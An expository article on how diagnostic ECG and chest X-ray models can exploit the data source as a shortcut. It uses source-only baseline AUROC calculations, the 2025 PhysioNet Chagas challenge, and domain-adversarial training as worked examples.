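In *Pooling cohorts for deep learning analysis*, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (2026) varied how a label was spread across sources to see whether diagnostic models would exploit the source, which Leinonen and colleagues had not done. The 2026 study used 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a long-term health study of British volunteers. A source here is a cohort, meaning the people enrolled in one study.

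The team first trained a convolutional network to identify which cohort each ECG came from. In five-fold cross-validation, it achieved an accuracy of 93.4% and an F1 score of 77.1%.

### Why the accuracy and the F1 score differ

A cohort's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the cohort's ECGs that the network assigns to it. Precision is the share of the ECGs assigned to the cohort that belong to it. An unweighted average of the cohorts' F1 scores gives a small cohort as much weight as a large one.

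An invented example with 1,000 ECGs shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| True cohort | ECGs | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 890 | 5 | 5 | 0.97 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 28 | 2 | 0.66 |
| C | 50 | 20 | 2 | 28 | 0.66 |

The network is right for 946 of the 1,000 ECGs, an accuracy of 94.6%, but its average F1 is only 0.76. It misses nearly half of the ECGs from B and C, which hardly affects the accuracy. If the three cohorts were the same size and the network recognised each as well as it does here, its accuracy would be about 70%.

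The published F1 score is probably a plain average of this kind, because calculating F1 from the pooled counts of all cohorts would give exactly the accuracy, and the two published figures are 16 points apart. If it is a plain average, the network must have distinguished between some of the Danish cohorts, because the score is higher than two simpler strategies could reach. With five cohorts, a network that always predicted the largest could average at most 0.20. One that only separated British from Danish ECGs, and assigned every Danish ECG to the largest Danish cohort, could average at most 0.40.

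### What the network may have recognised

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not attribute the network's performance to any known factor. They considered the ECG device, the software, and the participants' age, sex and other illnesses.

Other differences between the cohorts could still identify the source. Staff may have placed the electrodes slightly differently or let participants rest for longer before recording. Filter settings or file exports may have differed. Mains frequency is an unlikely clue because both countries use 50 Hz, but the amount of hum could still vary from clinic to clinic. The participants may also have differed in unrecorded ways, such as fitness. Several weak clues could identify a cohort together even if none could alone, and a search that takes one factor at a time might miss them.

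The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows how such clues can escape notice. Their network separated inpatient from emergency X-rays at Mount Sinai without error. The team realised only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Finding one clue may not be enough either. The study's hospital classifier relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, the classifier could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 out of 49 image regions on average, so hiding the token would not have stopped it from identifying the hospital.

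Until someone identifies what distinguishes the Danish ECGs from the British ones, nobody can design a filter to remove it or tell whether it is a batch effect or a real difference between the participants. Researchers can still measure whether it biases a diagnosis.

### Sex, diabetes and skewed rates

The second experiment used two outcomes, sex and diabetes. Sex was the easier one to predict, since a network can identify it from an ECG fairly reliably, whereas diabetes has no distinctive ECG pattern. For each outcome, the team compared data in which it was equally common in every cohort with data in which its rate differed between cohorts.

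Of the four combinations, only diabetes with skewed rates produced bias. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues conclude that pooling can introduce confounding if the outcome's rate varies between studies and the outcome is hard to identify.

The need for unequal rates follows from the arithmetic below. The role of difficulty is less certain, because the experiment compared only two outcomes, which also differ in other ways. For example, studies record sex almost without error, but some people with diabetes are undiagnosed.

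Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2017), in *Biomarker Combinations for Diagnosis and Prognosis in Multicenter Studies*, reached related conclusions about blood and urine tests. They call a centre a "case mix variable" if it affects only how common the disease is, a "calibration variable" if it affects only the measurements, and a "confounder" if it affects both. In their simulations, ignoring a case-mix difference did no harm. Ignoring a calibration difference made the pooled AUROC lower than the test's true performance in a new centre, because shifts between centres made sick and healthy people harder to tell apart. Ignoring a confounder in both building and evaluating the test tended to make the pooled AUROC too high.

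### How much the source alone can predict

The source-only baseline measures the effect of unequal diagnosis rates. Suppose there are two sources, A and B, and the diagnosis is more common in A. The baseline gives every recording from A the same score and every recording from B the same lower score. Let *a* be the share of all positive recordings that come from A, and *b* the share of all negative recordings that come from A.

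There are three ways to pair a random positive with a random negative:

- The positive comes from A and the negative from B, with probability a(1 − b). The baseline ranks the pair correctly.
- The positive comes from B and the negative from A, with probability (1 − a)b. The baseline ranks the pair wrongly.
- Both come from the same source, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Their scores are tied, which counts as half.

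Adding the correct pairs to half of the ties gives

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2.

This is a special case of a result in Muschelli (2019), *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*. The paper proves that the AUROC of any two-valued predictor is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here are *a* and 1 − *b*.

Take two sources with 1,000 recordings each.

| Source | Positive | Negative |
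|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 600 |
| B | 20 | 980 |
| Total | 420 | 1,580 |

Then a = 400/420 = 0.952 and b = 600/1,580 = 0.380, so the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.573/2 = 0.79. But the baseline cannot distinguish between patients from the same source, so its AUROC is 0.5 within A and within B.

If the prevalence is the same in both sources, A contributes the same share of the positives as of the negatives, so a = b and the baseline is exactly 0.5, regardless of the sources' relative sizes.

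When prevalences differ, the baseline depends heavily on how many recordings each source contributes. With the rates still at 40% and 2%, it drops to 0.57 if B contributes only 100 recordings, but is 0.80 if A contributes 100 and B 1,000. A recognisable source may matter little, as with the two Mount Sinai departments. A network could identify them perfectly, and pneumonia was somewhat more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), but the published counts give a baseline of only 0.51.

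The treatment of ties can change the result substantially. Muschelli found that most statistical software counts a tie as half, but two Stata commands gave 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data because one gave no credit for ties. Without that credit, the baseline of 0.79 above would be 0.59, and two equally large sources with equal prevalence would give 0.25 instead of 0.5.

A team can calculate this baseline from a table of counts alone, whether the data are ECGs from the 2025 Chagas challenge or brain scans from many sites.

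### Why a hard outcome leaves more room for bias

The same two sources also illustrate why difficulty might matter. Suppose a model recognises the source perfectly and combines it optimally with the medical evidence. By Bayes' rule, it adds the log odds of the disease in that source to the evidence from the signal. The log odds are ln(400/600) = −0.41 in A and ln(20/980) = −3.89 in B. The model's log odds are therefore 3.49 higher for a patient from A than for a patient from B with the same evidence from the signal.

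The effect of this head start on the ranking depends on how far apart the signal puts sick and healthy people. The next table assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread in sick and healthy people and the same distributions in both sources.

| AUROC within each source | Average gap between sick and healthy, in log odds | Pooled AUROC when the model also uses the source | Gain |
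|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.97 | 7.1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The source largely determines the ranking when an outcome is hard to predict from the medical data, but the medical evidence usually outweighs it when the outcome is easy to predict. The gain at 0.97 is small but not zero, so "no bias" for sex may mean a bias too small to detect.

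A high source-only baseline is therefore less worrying for a diagnosis that is plain from the signal. Right bundle branch block has a baseline of 0.83 in the five public ECG collections, but it visibly changes the shape of the heartbeat. A subtle condition with a baseline of 0.70 could be more prone to bias from the source. But inconsistent labels weaken this protection. If one collection uses a different code for the block, the shape of the heartbeat no longer determines the label, and knowing the collection again helps predict it.

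The X-ray experiment with artificial training sets, half from each hospital, tests part of this reasoning on real data, because pneumonia was fairly hard for the network to predict. Zech and colleagues measured the values in the last two columns below, and the baseline comes from the formula.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Source-only baseline | Pooled AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
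| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score at Indiana is lower in every skewed version than in the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The baseline is 0.71 in both of the milder versions, but the pooled AUROC is 0.860 in one and 0.807 in the other, so the baseline alone does not determine how much the pooled score rises.

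### Comparing a diagnostic model with the baseline

Whenever cohort confounding is possible, Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend training a baseline model to tell the cohorts apart and using it to assess how strong the confounding is. They add that the strength of the bias can be used to estimate unbiased results.

A trained baseline has an advantage over one calculated from counts, which assumes that the model always recognises the source. Suppose a classifier identifies each of two sources correctly with probability r, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Predicting the diagnosis from the classifier's guess then gives

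AUROC = ½ + (2r − 1)(a − b)/2.

The factor 2r − 1 measures how recognisable the source is, and a − b measures how unevenly the diagnosis is spread across the sources. If either is zero, the baseline is 0.5. In the example with 400 and 20 positives, the baseline falls from 0.79 to 0.73 if the classifier identifies the source correctly 90% of the time instead of always.

Comparing this baseline with a diagnostic model's score does not show whether the model used the source. Two models could both score 0.79 on the pooled example. One detects only the source, so its AUROC within each source is 0.5. The other detects the disease without using the source, and its AUROC within each source is 0.79. Both match the baseline, but only the second would be useful at a new hospital.

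Subtracting the source-only baseline is misleading for the X-rays too. The pneumonia network's pooled AUROC was only 0.07 above that baseline. Adding 0.07 to the chance level of 0.5 would give an "unbiased" AUROC of 0.57, far below the 0.805 and 0.733 that the network scored within the two hospitals.

The difference is small because the baseline already ranks most of the pairs in the pooled score correctly. By the full dataset's counts, about 73% of the pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not, and the baseline ranks all of these correctly. Only about 25% compare two patients from the same hospital. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and did as well within each hospital as the real network, would score about 0.93, almost exactly what the network scored. This is consistent with the network relying heavily on the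 hospital's signature, though sicker patients at Mount Sinai could have produced some of the same pattern.

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, tested the comparison with simulated brain data. In one simulation, the brain signal was related to the outcome only through a confounder. In another, it also carried its own information about the outcome. The confounder had the same relationship to the outcome in both, so it predicted the outcome equally well whether or not the signal carried its own information. They concluded that predicting the outcome from the confounder is not a reliable check by itself. Test sets in which the confounder and the outcome were unrelated gave the right answer in all their simulations.

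For a source, that means a test set in which the diagnosis is equally common across all sources. A classifier that uses only the source then scores 0.5, so a higher score cannot come from knowing the source alone. Chyzhyk and colleagues also recommend leave-source-out splits.

Another option is to compare patients only with others from the same source. Meisner and colleagues recommend a centre-adjusted AUROC, which averages the AUROCs within each centre, weighted by each centre's share of the positive cases. For the pneumonia network this is 0.80, compared with 0.931 for the pooled images. The adjustment removes the advantage of ranking one hospital's patients above another's, but not the advantage of shortcuts within a hospital, such as recognising a department.

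Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, propose dividing a model's performance into a part that the confounders can explain and a part independent of them. They control for confounders after the model has made its predictions, because correcting each input variable beforehand can leave information about the confounders that a machine learning model can still use. In pooled ECG data, a simple version would predict the diagnosis first from the source alone and then from the source and the model's score together. If adding the score improves the prediction, the score contains information about the diagnosis that the source does not, though that information could still come from another confounder, such as age.

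All of these checks need enough positive cases in each source. Source B in the invented example has only 20, so even a balanced test would give a very uncertain estimate of how well a model detects the disease there.

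## The 2025 Chagas challenge: how spectra revealed where an ECG came from

A source-only baseline scores highest when prevalence differs sharply between sources, and the training data for the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge are an extreme case. They combine three sources, including one in which every patient had Chagas disease and another in which the organisers assumed that nobody did. *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tested for source signatures and then altered the hidden test data to make those signatures less useful.

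Teams in the contest built models to detect Chagas disease from ECGs. Insects spread this parasitic infection in Latin America, and it affects more than 10.5 million people. It often begins in childhood and becomes lifelong. People may have few or no symptoms at first, but some later develop cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease that can cause irregular rhythms and heart failure. A blood test for antibodies can confirm the infection, but clinics in the affected regions cannot test everyone. The heart damage often shows in an ECG, so a model could help clinics choose whom to test first. In the contest, 111 teams submitted 1,317 entries.

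### Six datasets with very different prevalence

A source here is a dataset. Teams trained their models on the first three datasets in the table, and the organisers kept the other three hidden for scoring. All six datasets are Brazilian except PTB-XL, which is German.

| Dataset | Use | ECGs | Prevalence | Basis of the label | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | Training | 335,621 | 1.92% | Patients' own reports | 400 |
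| SaMi-Trop | Training | 1,631 | 100% | Blood test | 400 |
| PTB-XL | Training | 21,779 | 0% | Location in Europe | 500 |
| REDS-II | Validation and test | 1,979 | 53.48% | Blood test | 300 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | Test | 3,854 | 28.50% | Blood test | 300 to 1,000 |
| ELSA-Brasil | Test | 13,739 | 2.04% | Blood test | 300 |

The contest's official page, PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, calls the CODE-15% labels "weak" because they rely on what patients reported, and the SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL labels "strong". Among the strongly labeled training recordings, the source therefore determines the label. If a team had trained only on those two datasets to avoid the weak labels, its training data would have had a source-only AUROC of 1.

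The training files also differed in ways that can be detected without analyzing the signal. PTB-XL recordings last 10 seconds and date from 1989 to 1996. CODE-15% recordings last 7.3 or 10.2 seconds and date from 2010 to 2016, and most SaMi-Trop recordings are also one of these two lengths. The text file accompanying each training ECG had a line naming its source.

Teams could not properly check for a shortcut with leave-source-out cross-validation on these data. PTB-XL has no positive cases and SaMi-Trop has no negative ones, so neither alone can test whether a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Holding out CODE-15% leaves only those two sources for training, where the source completely determines the diagnosis.

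### The score: cases found in the top 5%

The organisers scored each model by the share of true Chagas cases that it placed in the top-ranked 5% of ECGs, since 5% is roughly the share of patients that Brazil can test. A model ranks n ECGs by their predicted probability of Chagas disease. With k equal to 0.05n, rounded down,

score = (Chagas cases among the top k) / (all Chagas cases).

If ECGs tie at the cutoff, the score is the average over all possible orders of the tied ECGs. A model that gives every patient the same probability therefore scores 0.05, the same as choosing patients at random.

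The highest possible score is the smaller of 1 and 0.05/π, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, all cases fit in the top 5%, so a perfect model scores 1. At 50%, only a tenth of the cases fit, so a perfect model scores 0.10.

The score also determines what fraction of the blood tests would be positive. At a prevalence of 2%, a model that scores 0.25 finds a quarter of the cases, and one in ten of the patients it selects has the disease, compared with one in fifty if patients were selected at random.

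Unlike the AUROC, the score depends only on the top of the ranking. A small group of recordings that are certain to be positive, such as SaMi-Trop in the training data, can raise it considerably.

### Identifying the dataset from the power spectrum

Reyna and colleagues wanted to know whether diagnostic models might learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease. They tested whether the frequencies in an ECG were enough to identify its dataset:

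1. They resampled every lead to 250 Hz, so that differences in sampling rate would not identify the dataset directly.
2. They standardised each lead by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. They computed the power spectrum, which shows how much of the signal's power lies at each frequency.
4. They trained a random forest to predict the dataset from features of the spectrum.
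5. They tested it on 1,200 ECGs, 200 from each dataset.

Standardising gives every lead the same total power, so the spectrum shows how that power is divided among frequencies, regardless of the heartbeats' amplitude or the machine's scaling. Resampling to 250 Hz limits the spectrum to frequencies up to 125 Hz.

The team used Welch's method to compute the spectrum. It cuts the recording into overlapping segments, fades each segment out at both ends, and uses a Fourier transform to split it into frequencies. It then averages the squared strengths over the segments. If X_j(f) is the transform of segment j at frequency f, the estimate for J segments is

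P(f) = c · (1/J) · Σⱼ |X_j(f)|²,

where c is a constant that depends on the sampling rate and the fading. Averaging makes the estimate less noisy, but shorter segments blur neighbouring frequencies together. For example, two-second segments that overlap by half would give nine segments in a ten-second ECG and a resolution of 0.5 Hz. That is fine enough to separate 50 Hz from 60 Hz easily.

A power spectrum contains no information about when anything happens in the recording. A diagnostic network that receives the full waveform has at least as much information about the recording's source as this classifier did, and probably more.

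The classifier was good at telling the datasets apart. Reyna and colleagues present the result as a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier gave each of its six possible answers for ECGs from each dataset. Each dataset contributed the same number of ECGs, so chance accuracy was 16.7%.

Some of the errors were mix-ups between REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, which have similar spectra. The organisers suggest shared patterns or similar hardware as the reason. The patients may also be a reason, since both datasets include many people with symptoms of Chagas heart disease.

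### Which frequencies mattered

The team measured how much each frequency helped the random forest sort the ECGs by dataset. Each tree repeatedly splits its ECGs into two groups, and a useful split leaves each group less mixed. The usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of ECGs from dataset i. It is 0.83 for an even mix of six datasets and 0 for a group from a single dataset. A frequency's importance is the average reduction in impurity from the splits that use it.

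Three frequency bands stood out: 0–3 Hz, 50–70 Hz and 115–125 Hz. The second contains both mains frequencies, 60 Hz in Brazil and 50 Hz in Germany. The third contains 120 Hz, twice the Brazilian mains frequency. Interference appears there when the mains hum is not a pure sine wave. The importance scores peaked near 60 and 120 Hz, which Reyna and colleagues attribute to mains interference.

Mains frequency can separate PTB-XL from the other datasets but not the five Brazilian ones from each other, so the classifier must have used the amount of hum or other clues to tell those apart. The amount of hum depends on the clinic's wiring, the contact between electrodes and skin, and the machine's notch filter. The 115–125 Hz band is also at the top of the spectrum, where resampling and the machines' low-pass filters may leave traces.

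The lowest band, 0–3 Hz, is harder to interpret. A heart that beats 60 times a minute produces power at 1 Hz and its multiples, so heart rate affects this band, as do slow drift and high-pass filters. Chagas disease can slow the heart. In a separate analysis in the same article, a very slow rhythm was among the ECG findings that contributed most to predicting the disease. Part of the band's importance could therefore come from differences between patients.

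The check did not control for disease. All 200 SaMi-Trop ECGs came from people with Chagas cardiomyopathy, and presumably none of the PTB-XL ECGs did. Training the classifier only on Chagas-negative ECGs from the five datasets other than SaMi-Trop would have removed this difference. The SaMi-Trop ECGs could have been compared with the Chagas-positive ECGs in CODE-15%.

Repeat recordings may also be a problem. REDS-II contains 1,979 ECGs from only 631 patients, and the organisers do not mention keeping each patient's recordings on the same side of the split.

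The importance scores also do not show whether a classifier could still identify the source if the hum were removed. The team did not report retraining the forest without the three bands. The forest might still have identified the source, as Altman's source classifier did after a filter had weakened the hum.

### Predicting Chagas disease from mains hum

One of the competing teams showed that mains hum could also predict the diagnosis. In *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas*, Dupont and Povinelli applied a logistic regression to the three training datasets, with the signal at 50 or 60 Hz as its only input. It distinguished patients with Chagas disease from those without it better than chance. More complex models also picked up these frequencies. Because the hum has nothing to do with the infection, the team suppressed it for the rest of their analysis.

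An above-chance result could still reflect a small effect. The published counts show how much, in the full training set, one could learn about the diagnosis from the country or the exact dataset.

| Dataset | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 6,444 | 329,177 |
| SaMi-Trop | 1,631 | 0 |
| PTB-XL | 0 | 21,779 |
| Total | 8,075 | 350,956 |

The baselines below are derived from these counts; the organisers did not calculate them. With three sources, the best source-only ranking puts SaMi-Trop first, CODE-15% second and PTB-XL last. As in the two-source case, the AUROC is the share of positive–negative pairs ranked correctly plus half the share of tied pairs.

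SaMi-Trop supplies 20.2% of the positives, and these rank above every negative, so 20.2% of positive-negative pairs are in the right order. The other 79.8% of positives come from CODE-15% and rank above the 6.2% of negatives that come from PTB-XL, which adds another 5.0% of pairs. The remaining 74.9% of pairs compare two CODE-15% patients and are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.202 + 0.050 + 0.749/2, or about 0.63.

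The Challenge score is based on the top 5% of the ranking, which is 17,951 of the 359,031 ECGs. The 1,631 SaMi-Trop ECGs rank first, and all are positive. The other 16,320 are random CODE-15% recordings, of which 1.92%, or about 313, are positive. The top 5% therefore contains 1,944 of the 8,075 positive cases, or 24%.

| What the model knows about the recording | AUROC | Cases found in the top 5% |
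|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 5% |
| Whether it is Brazilian or German | 0.53 | 5.3% |
| Whether it belongs to SaMi-Trop | 0.60 | 24% |
| Which of the three datasets it belongs to | 0.63 | 24% |

Knowing the country barely helps, because most people without Chagas disease in the training data are Brazilian too. Almost all the benefit comes from recognising SaMi-Trop, which makes up less than 0.5% of the recordings. SaMi-Trop is harder to recognise than PTB-XL because it shares a country, a mains frequency and a sampling rate with CODE-15%. If mains hum helps to separate SaMi-Trop from CODE-15%, the difference must be in the hum's strength.

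SaMi-Trop patients have cardiomyopathy, which often changes the ECG, so a model that detects only heart damage would rank many of them near the top. A model that uses a shortcut to identify the ECG's source could also rank them first. Either model could score highly in random-split cross-validation.

The baseline also depends on how a team weights the datasets. SaMi-Trop is tiny but has reliable labels, so a team might reasonably sample its ECGs more often during training. If a team drew equally from all three datasets, the source-only AUROC would be above 0.99, and the country alone would give 0.75. A single-frequency classifier could then score much higher than on the full training set.

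### How the organisers changed the hidden data

The organisers left the source signatures in the training data, so models could still learn them. They changed the hidden validation and test data so that relying on these signatures would be less useful there.

First, they brought the prevalence of Chagas in each hidden dataset close to 2%. ELSA-Brasil was already at 2.04%. In REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, they lowered the prevalence by adding slightly altered copies of the Chagas-negative ECGs. Then they made six changes to the records.

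| What they changed | How |
|---|---|
| Scale of the stored numbers | One of five random settings, with the actual voltages preserved |
| Zero point of the stored numbers | One of seven random settings, with the actual voltages preserved |
| Noise | Baseline drift, electrode movement or muscle noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40, 45 or 50 decibels |
| Filter | A random setting from 40–55, 60–75 or 80–90 Hz |
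| Sampling rate | A random choice from 300 to 1,000 Hz, in steps of 100 |
| Source information | Source names removed and records renamed at random |

The original prevalences would have made a pooled score easy to inflate. By the same calculation, ranking the unaltered test ECGs by source alone would have given an AUROC of 0.83. A model could not have learned this ranking directly, because the hidden datasets were not in the training data, but it might have come close by giving high scores to any ECG that resembled those in SaMi-Trop. When prevalence is matched across sources, ranking by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.50.

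The scoring rule was a second safeguard. PhysioNet (2025) announced that it had ranked teams by the mean of their scores on the three test datasets. All the ECGs in a dataset came from the same source, so a model that recognised only the source would score 0.05 on each dataset. The prevalence still had to be matched to make the three scores comparable. Half of the original REDS-II test ECGs were positive, so a perfect model would have scored only 0.10 on them.

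Some of the signal changes were probably too mild to hide the source. At 40 decibels, the added noise has one ten-thousandth of the signal's power, and none of the three kinds of noise resembles mains hum. The effect of the filters is less clear because the article does not specify their type. If the settings are low-pass cutoffs, the filters would have weakened the 120 Hz component in every record, but they would have weakened the 60 Hz hum mainly in the one-third of records with the lowest cutoffs.

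The organisers also give differing accounts of which records they altered. The preprint *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes the noise, filters and resampling only for REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3. The 2026 article describes them for all validation and test records.

Running the source classifier again on the altered records would have shown whether the changes worked. Reyna and colleagues report no such test, and they cite their supplement only for an analysis of which ECG findings predict Chagas disease. For the three hidden datasets, accuracy near 33% on a balanced test, the level expected by chance, would have suggested that the spectral signatures were mostly gone. The test would need to keep all copies of an ECG together in either the training set or the test set.

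The copies also make the scores less precise than they would be with the same number of distinct records. The REDS-II test set grew from 560 to 13,720 records, so each of its 280 negative ECGs presumably appears about 48 times. The top 5% contains 686 records, and copies of just fourteen or fifteen high-scoring negative ECGs could fill nearly all of it.

### Why scores fell on the hidden datasets

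The median team scored 0.275 on the REDS-II test data, 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. The organisers also tested three approaches for comparison. The first averaged the predictions of the ten entries that had done best on the test set, so its scores are somewhat inflated. The second was a classifier that predicted Chagas disease from the 150 diagnostic scores given to each recording by ECGFounder, a large network pretrained on general ECG diagnosis. The third was an older network for detecting Chagas disease, trained on CODE-15% and SaMi-Trop.

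| Test dataset | Median team | Average of ten entries | ECGFounder classifier | Older Chagas network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDS-II | 0.275 | 0.389 | 0.314 | 0.114 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.089 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.118 |

The conference paper *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small drop on SaMi-Trop 3 to different ECG devices and clinical practices. The evidence for this is weak. The REDS-II test set has only 280 positive ECGs, which alone gives the 0.039 difference between the two medians a standard error of about 0.03. Repeat patients and copied negatives add to the uncertainty. Every team's model was tested on the same patients, so taking the median over teams does little to reduce it.

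The median on the separate REDS-II validation data was 0.279, which makes a real difference somewhat more likely. But SaMi-Trop 3 was not harder by every measure. The average of ten entries had a higher AUROC on SaMi-Trop 3 (0.774) than on REDS-II (0.753).

The drop on ELSA-Brasil is too large to be chance, and the AUROC also fell, to 0.598. Most people in this dataset had no symptoms. The conference paper says the drop is likely because they had neither Chagas cardiomyopathy nor known cardiovascular disease. An ECG may show little sign of an infection that has not yet damaged the heart. The models were also trained partly on SaMi-Trop, where every patient had cardiomyopathy, so they may have learned to recognise heart damage more than infection.

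Equipment could still have contributed. The preprint attributes the lower scores on ELSA-Brasil to both the patients and the different ECG machines and collection practices. But the SaMi-Trop 3 recordings had several sampling rates and probably came from a range of devices, and the models still performed reasonably well on them, so a change of equipment alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

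The ECGFounder classifier showed much the same pattern as the contest entries. This fits the explanation based on symptoms, because the classifier relied on scores for recognised heart abnormalities, which should be less common in people without heart disease. But those scores could also contain information about the source. The older Chagas network did no worse on ELSA-Brasil than on the other datasets, though it did so poorly on all of them that its performance could hardly have dropped further.

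Comparing patients within one dataset would help separate the two explanations. In REDS-II, for example, researchers could test how well the models identify infected people with and without heart damage, comparing both groups with the same uninfected patients. If the models did as badly on the infected people without heart damage as they did on ELSA-Brasil, equipment would not be needed to explain the drop.

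## Attempts to keep ECG models from using the source

A model in the Chagas challenge could improve its training score by recognising which dataset an ECG came from, but this helped little on the hidden data. Reyna and colleagues report that very few teams dealt explicitly with differences between the databases. Those that did tried a range of remedies and finished from first to 36th out of 40. Unless stated otherwise, each score below is the challenge score, which is the share of Chagas cases that a model places in its top-ranked 5%. Random ranking scores 0.05.

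### How domain-adversarial training works

The most ambitious remedy was domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. Team DEbuggers applied it in *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues, 2025). They kept the large pretrained network ECGFounder fixed and trained three small networks on its embeddings.

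1. ECGFounder converts each ECG, filtered to 1–30 Hz, into an embedding.
2. A feature extractor combines the embedding with the patient's age and sex, and outputs 1,056 numbers, the shared features.
3. A diagnosis head predicts Chagas disease from the shared features.
4. A source head predicts from the same features whether the ECG came from CODE-15% or PTB-XL.
5. Training adjusts each head to reduce its own error.
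6. Training adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the diagnosis head's error and to increase the source head's error.

The last step uses a reversed gradient. The gradient of an error shows how it would change if each weight in the network changed slightly, and training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Here the source head's gradient changes sign before it reaches the feature extractor. If θ stands for the extractor's weights, L_diagnosis and L_source for the two errors, and η for the step size, each update is

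θ ← θ − η · (∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − λ · ∂L_source/∂θ).

The weighting λ sets how much the source matters relative to the diagnosis. Haidamous and colleagues increased it during training according to

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10t)) − 1,

where t is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The slow start gives the source head time to learn something before its gradient affects the features.

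Suppose that giving a feature slightly more weight would lower the diagnosis error by 0.02 and the source error by 0.05. With λ at 0.2, training increases the weight, because the gain of 0.02 exceeds the penalty of 0.01 (0.2 × 0.05). With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.05, so training reduces the weight. The calculation is the same whether the feature is mains hum or a sign of heart damage that is more common in one source.

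If the method works, the source head's accuracy ends up near chance. A better classifier might still find the source signature, so this result alone does not show that the signature is gone. A new probe trained on the finished features would be a stronger test, but none of the three adversarial entries described here reports one.

### Why the source head used only negative cases

Haidamous and colleagues trained the source head only on Chagas-negative ECGs because PTB-XL contains no Chagas cases. If the source head had also been given positive ECGs, it could have learned that signs of Chagas disease rule out PTB-XL, and the reversed gradient would then have removed those signs from the shared features.

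Their labels weakened this protection. They distrusted the self-reported diagnoses in CODE-15%, so they counted its normal ECGs as negative and treated its abnormal ones as unlabelled. In PTB-XL they counted every ECG as negative, so any abnormal ECG among the negatives came from PTB-XL. The source head could therefore use heart abnormalities to identify the source, and the reversed gradient could then train the model to suppress them.

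The source head also had no output for SaMi-Trop, so the adversarial training did not directly penalise features that separate SaMi-Trop from CODE-15%. SaMi-Trop was the dataset a model would gain most from recognising, because it supplied all the labelled positives and only 286 negatives, which were normal ECGs that the team had relabelled. The team drew labelled examples equally from the three datasets, so by the formula for a source-only baseline, recognising SaMi-Trop would give an AUROC of about 0.96 on those examples.

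### From 0.585 in cross-validation to 0.144 on the test data

The finished algorithm scored 0.585 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.350 on the hidden validation data and 0.144 on the hidden test data. Haidamous and colleagues give their rank as 35th of 40, while the organisers' later table puts them 34th. The team also reported cross-validation results as it added each component. Each row includes the components in all the rows above it.

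| Component added | Challenge score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder with a simple classifier | 0.712 | 0.511 |
| Artificial distortions of the training ECGs | 0.731 | 0.471 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.285 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (seeks weights whose error changes little if they shift) | 0.762 | 0.505 |
| Three predictions from one network, averaged | 0.730 | 0.574 |
| FixMatch (learns from confident guesses on unlabelled ECGs) | 0.744 | 0.567 |
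| COME (adjusts the model to each test ECG) | 0.585 | 0.440 |

Adding domain-adversarial training raised the challenge score by 0.034 but cut the F1 score from 0.471 to 0.285. The scores can move in opposite directions because the challenge score depends only on how the model ranks cases, while F1 depends on the threshold for classifying a case as positive. Haidamous and colleagues considered F1 the better guide. They argue that cross-validation underestimates the benefit of adversarial training, which should appear mainly on new sources.

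That argument is reasonable, but the table is not enough to confirm it. Each fold contained the same sources as the training data, so a model that lost a useful shortcut should have scored lower. The small rise may be noise, since the final algorithm's scores had a standard deviation of 0.077 across folds. It is also consistent with the model still being able to recognise SaMi-Trop. The team reports no score on the hidden data for a version without the adversarial part.

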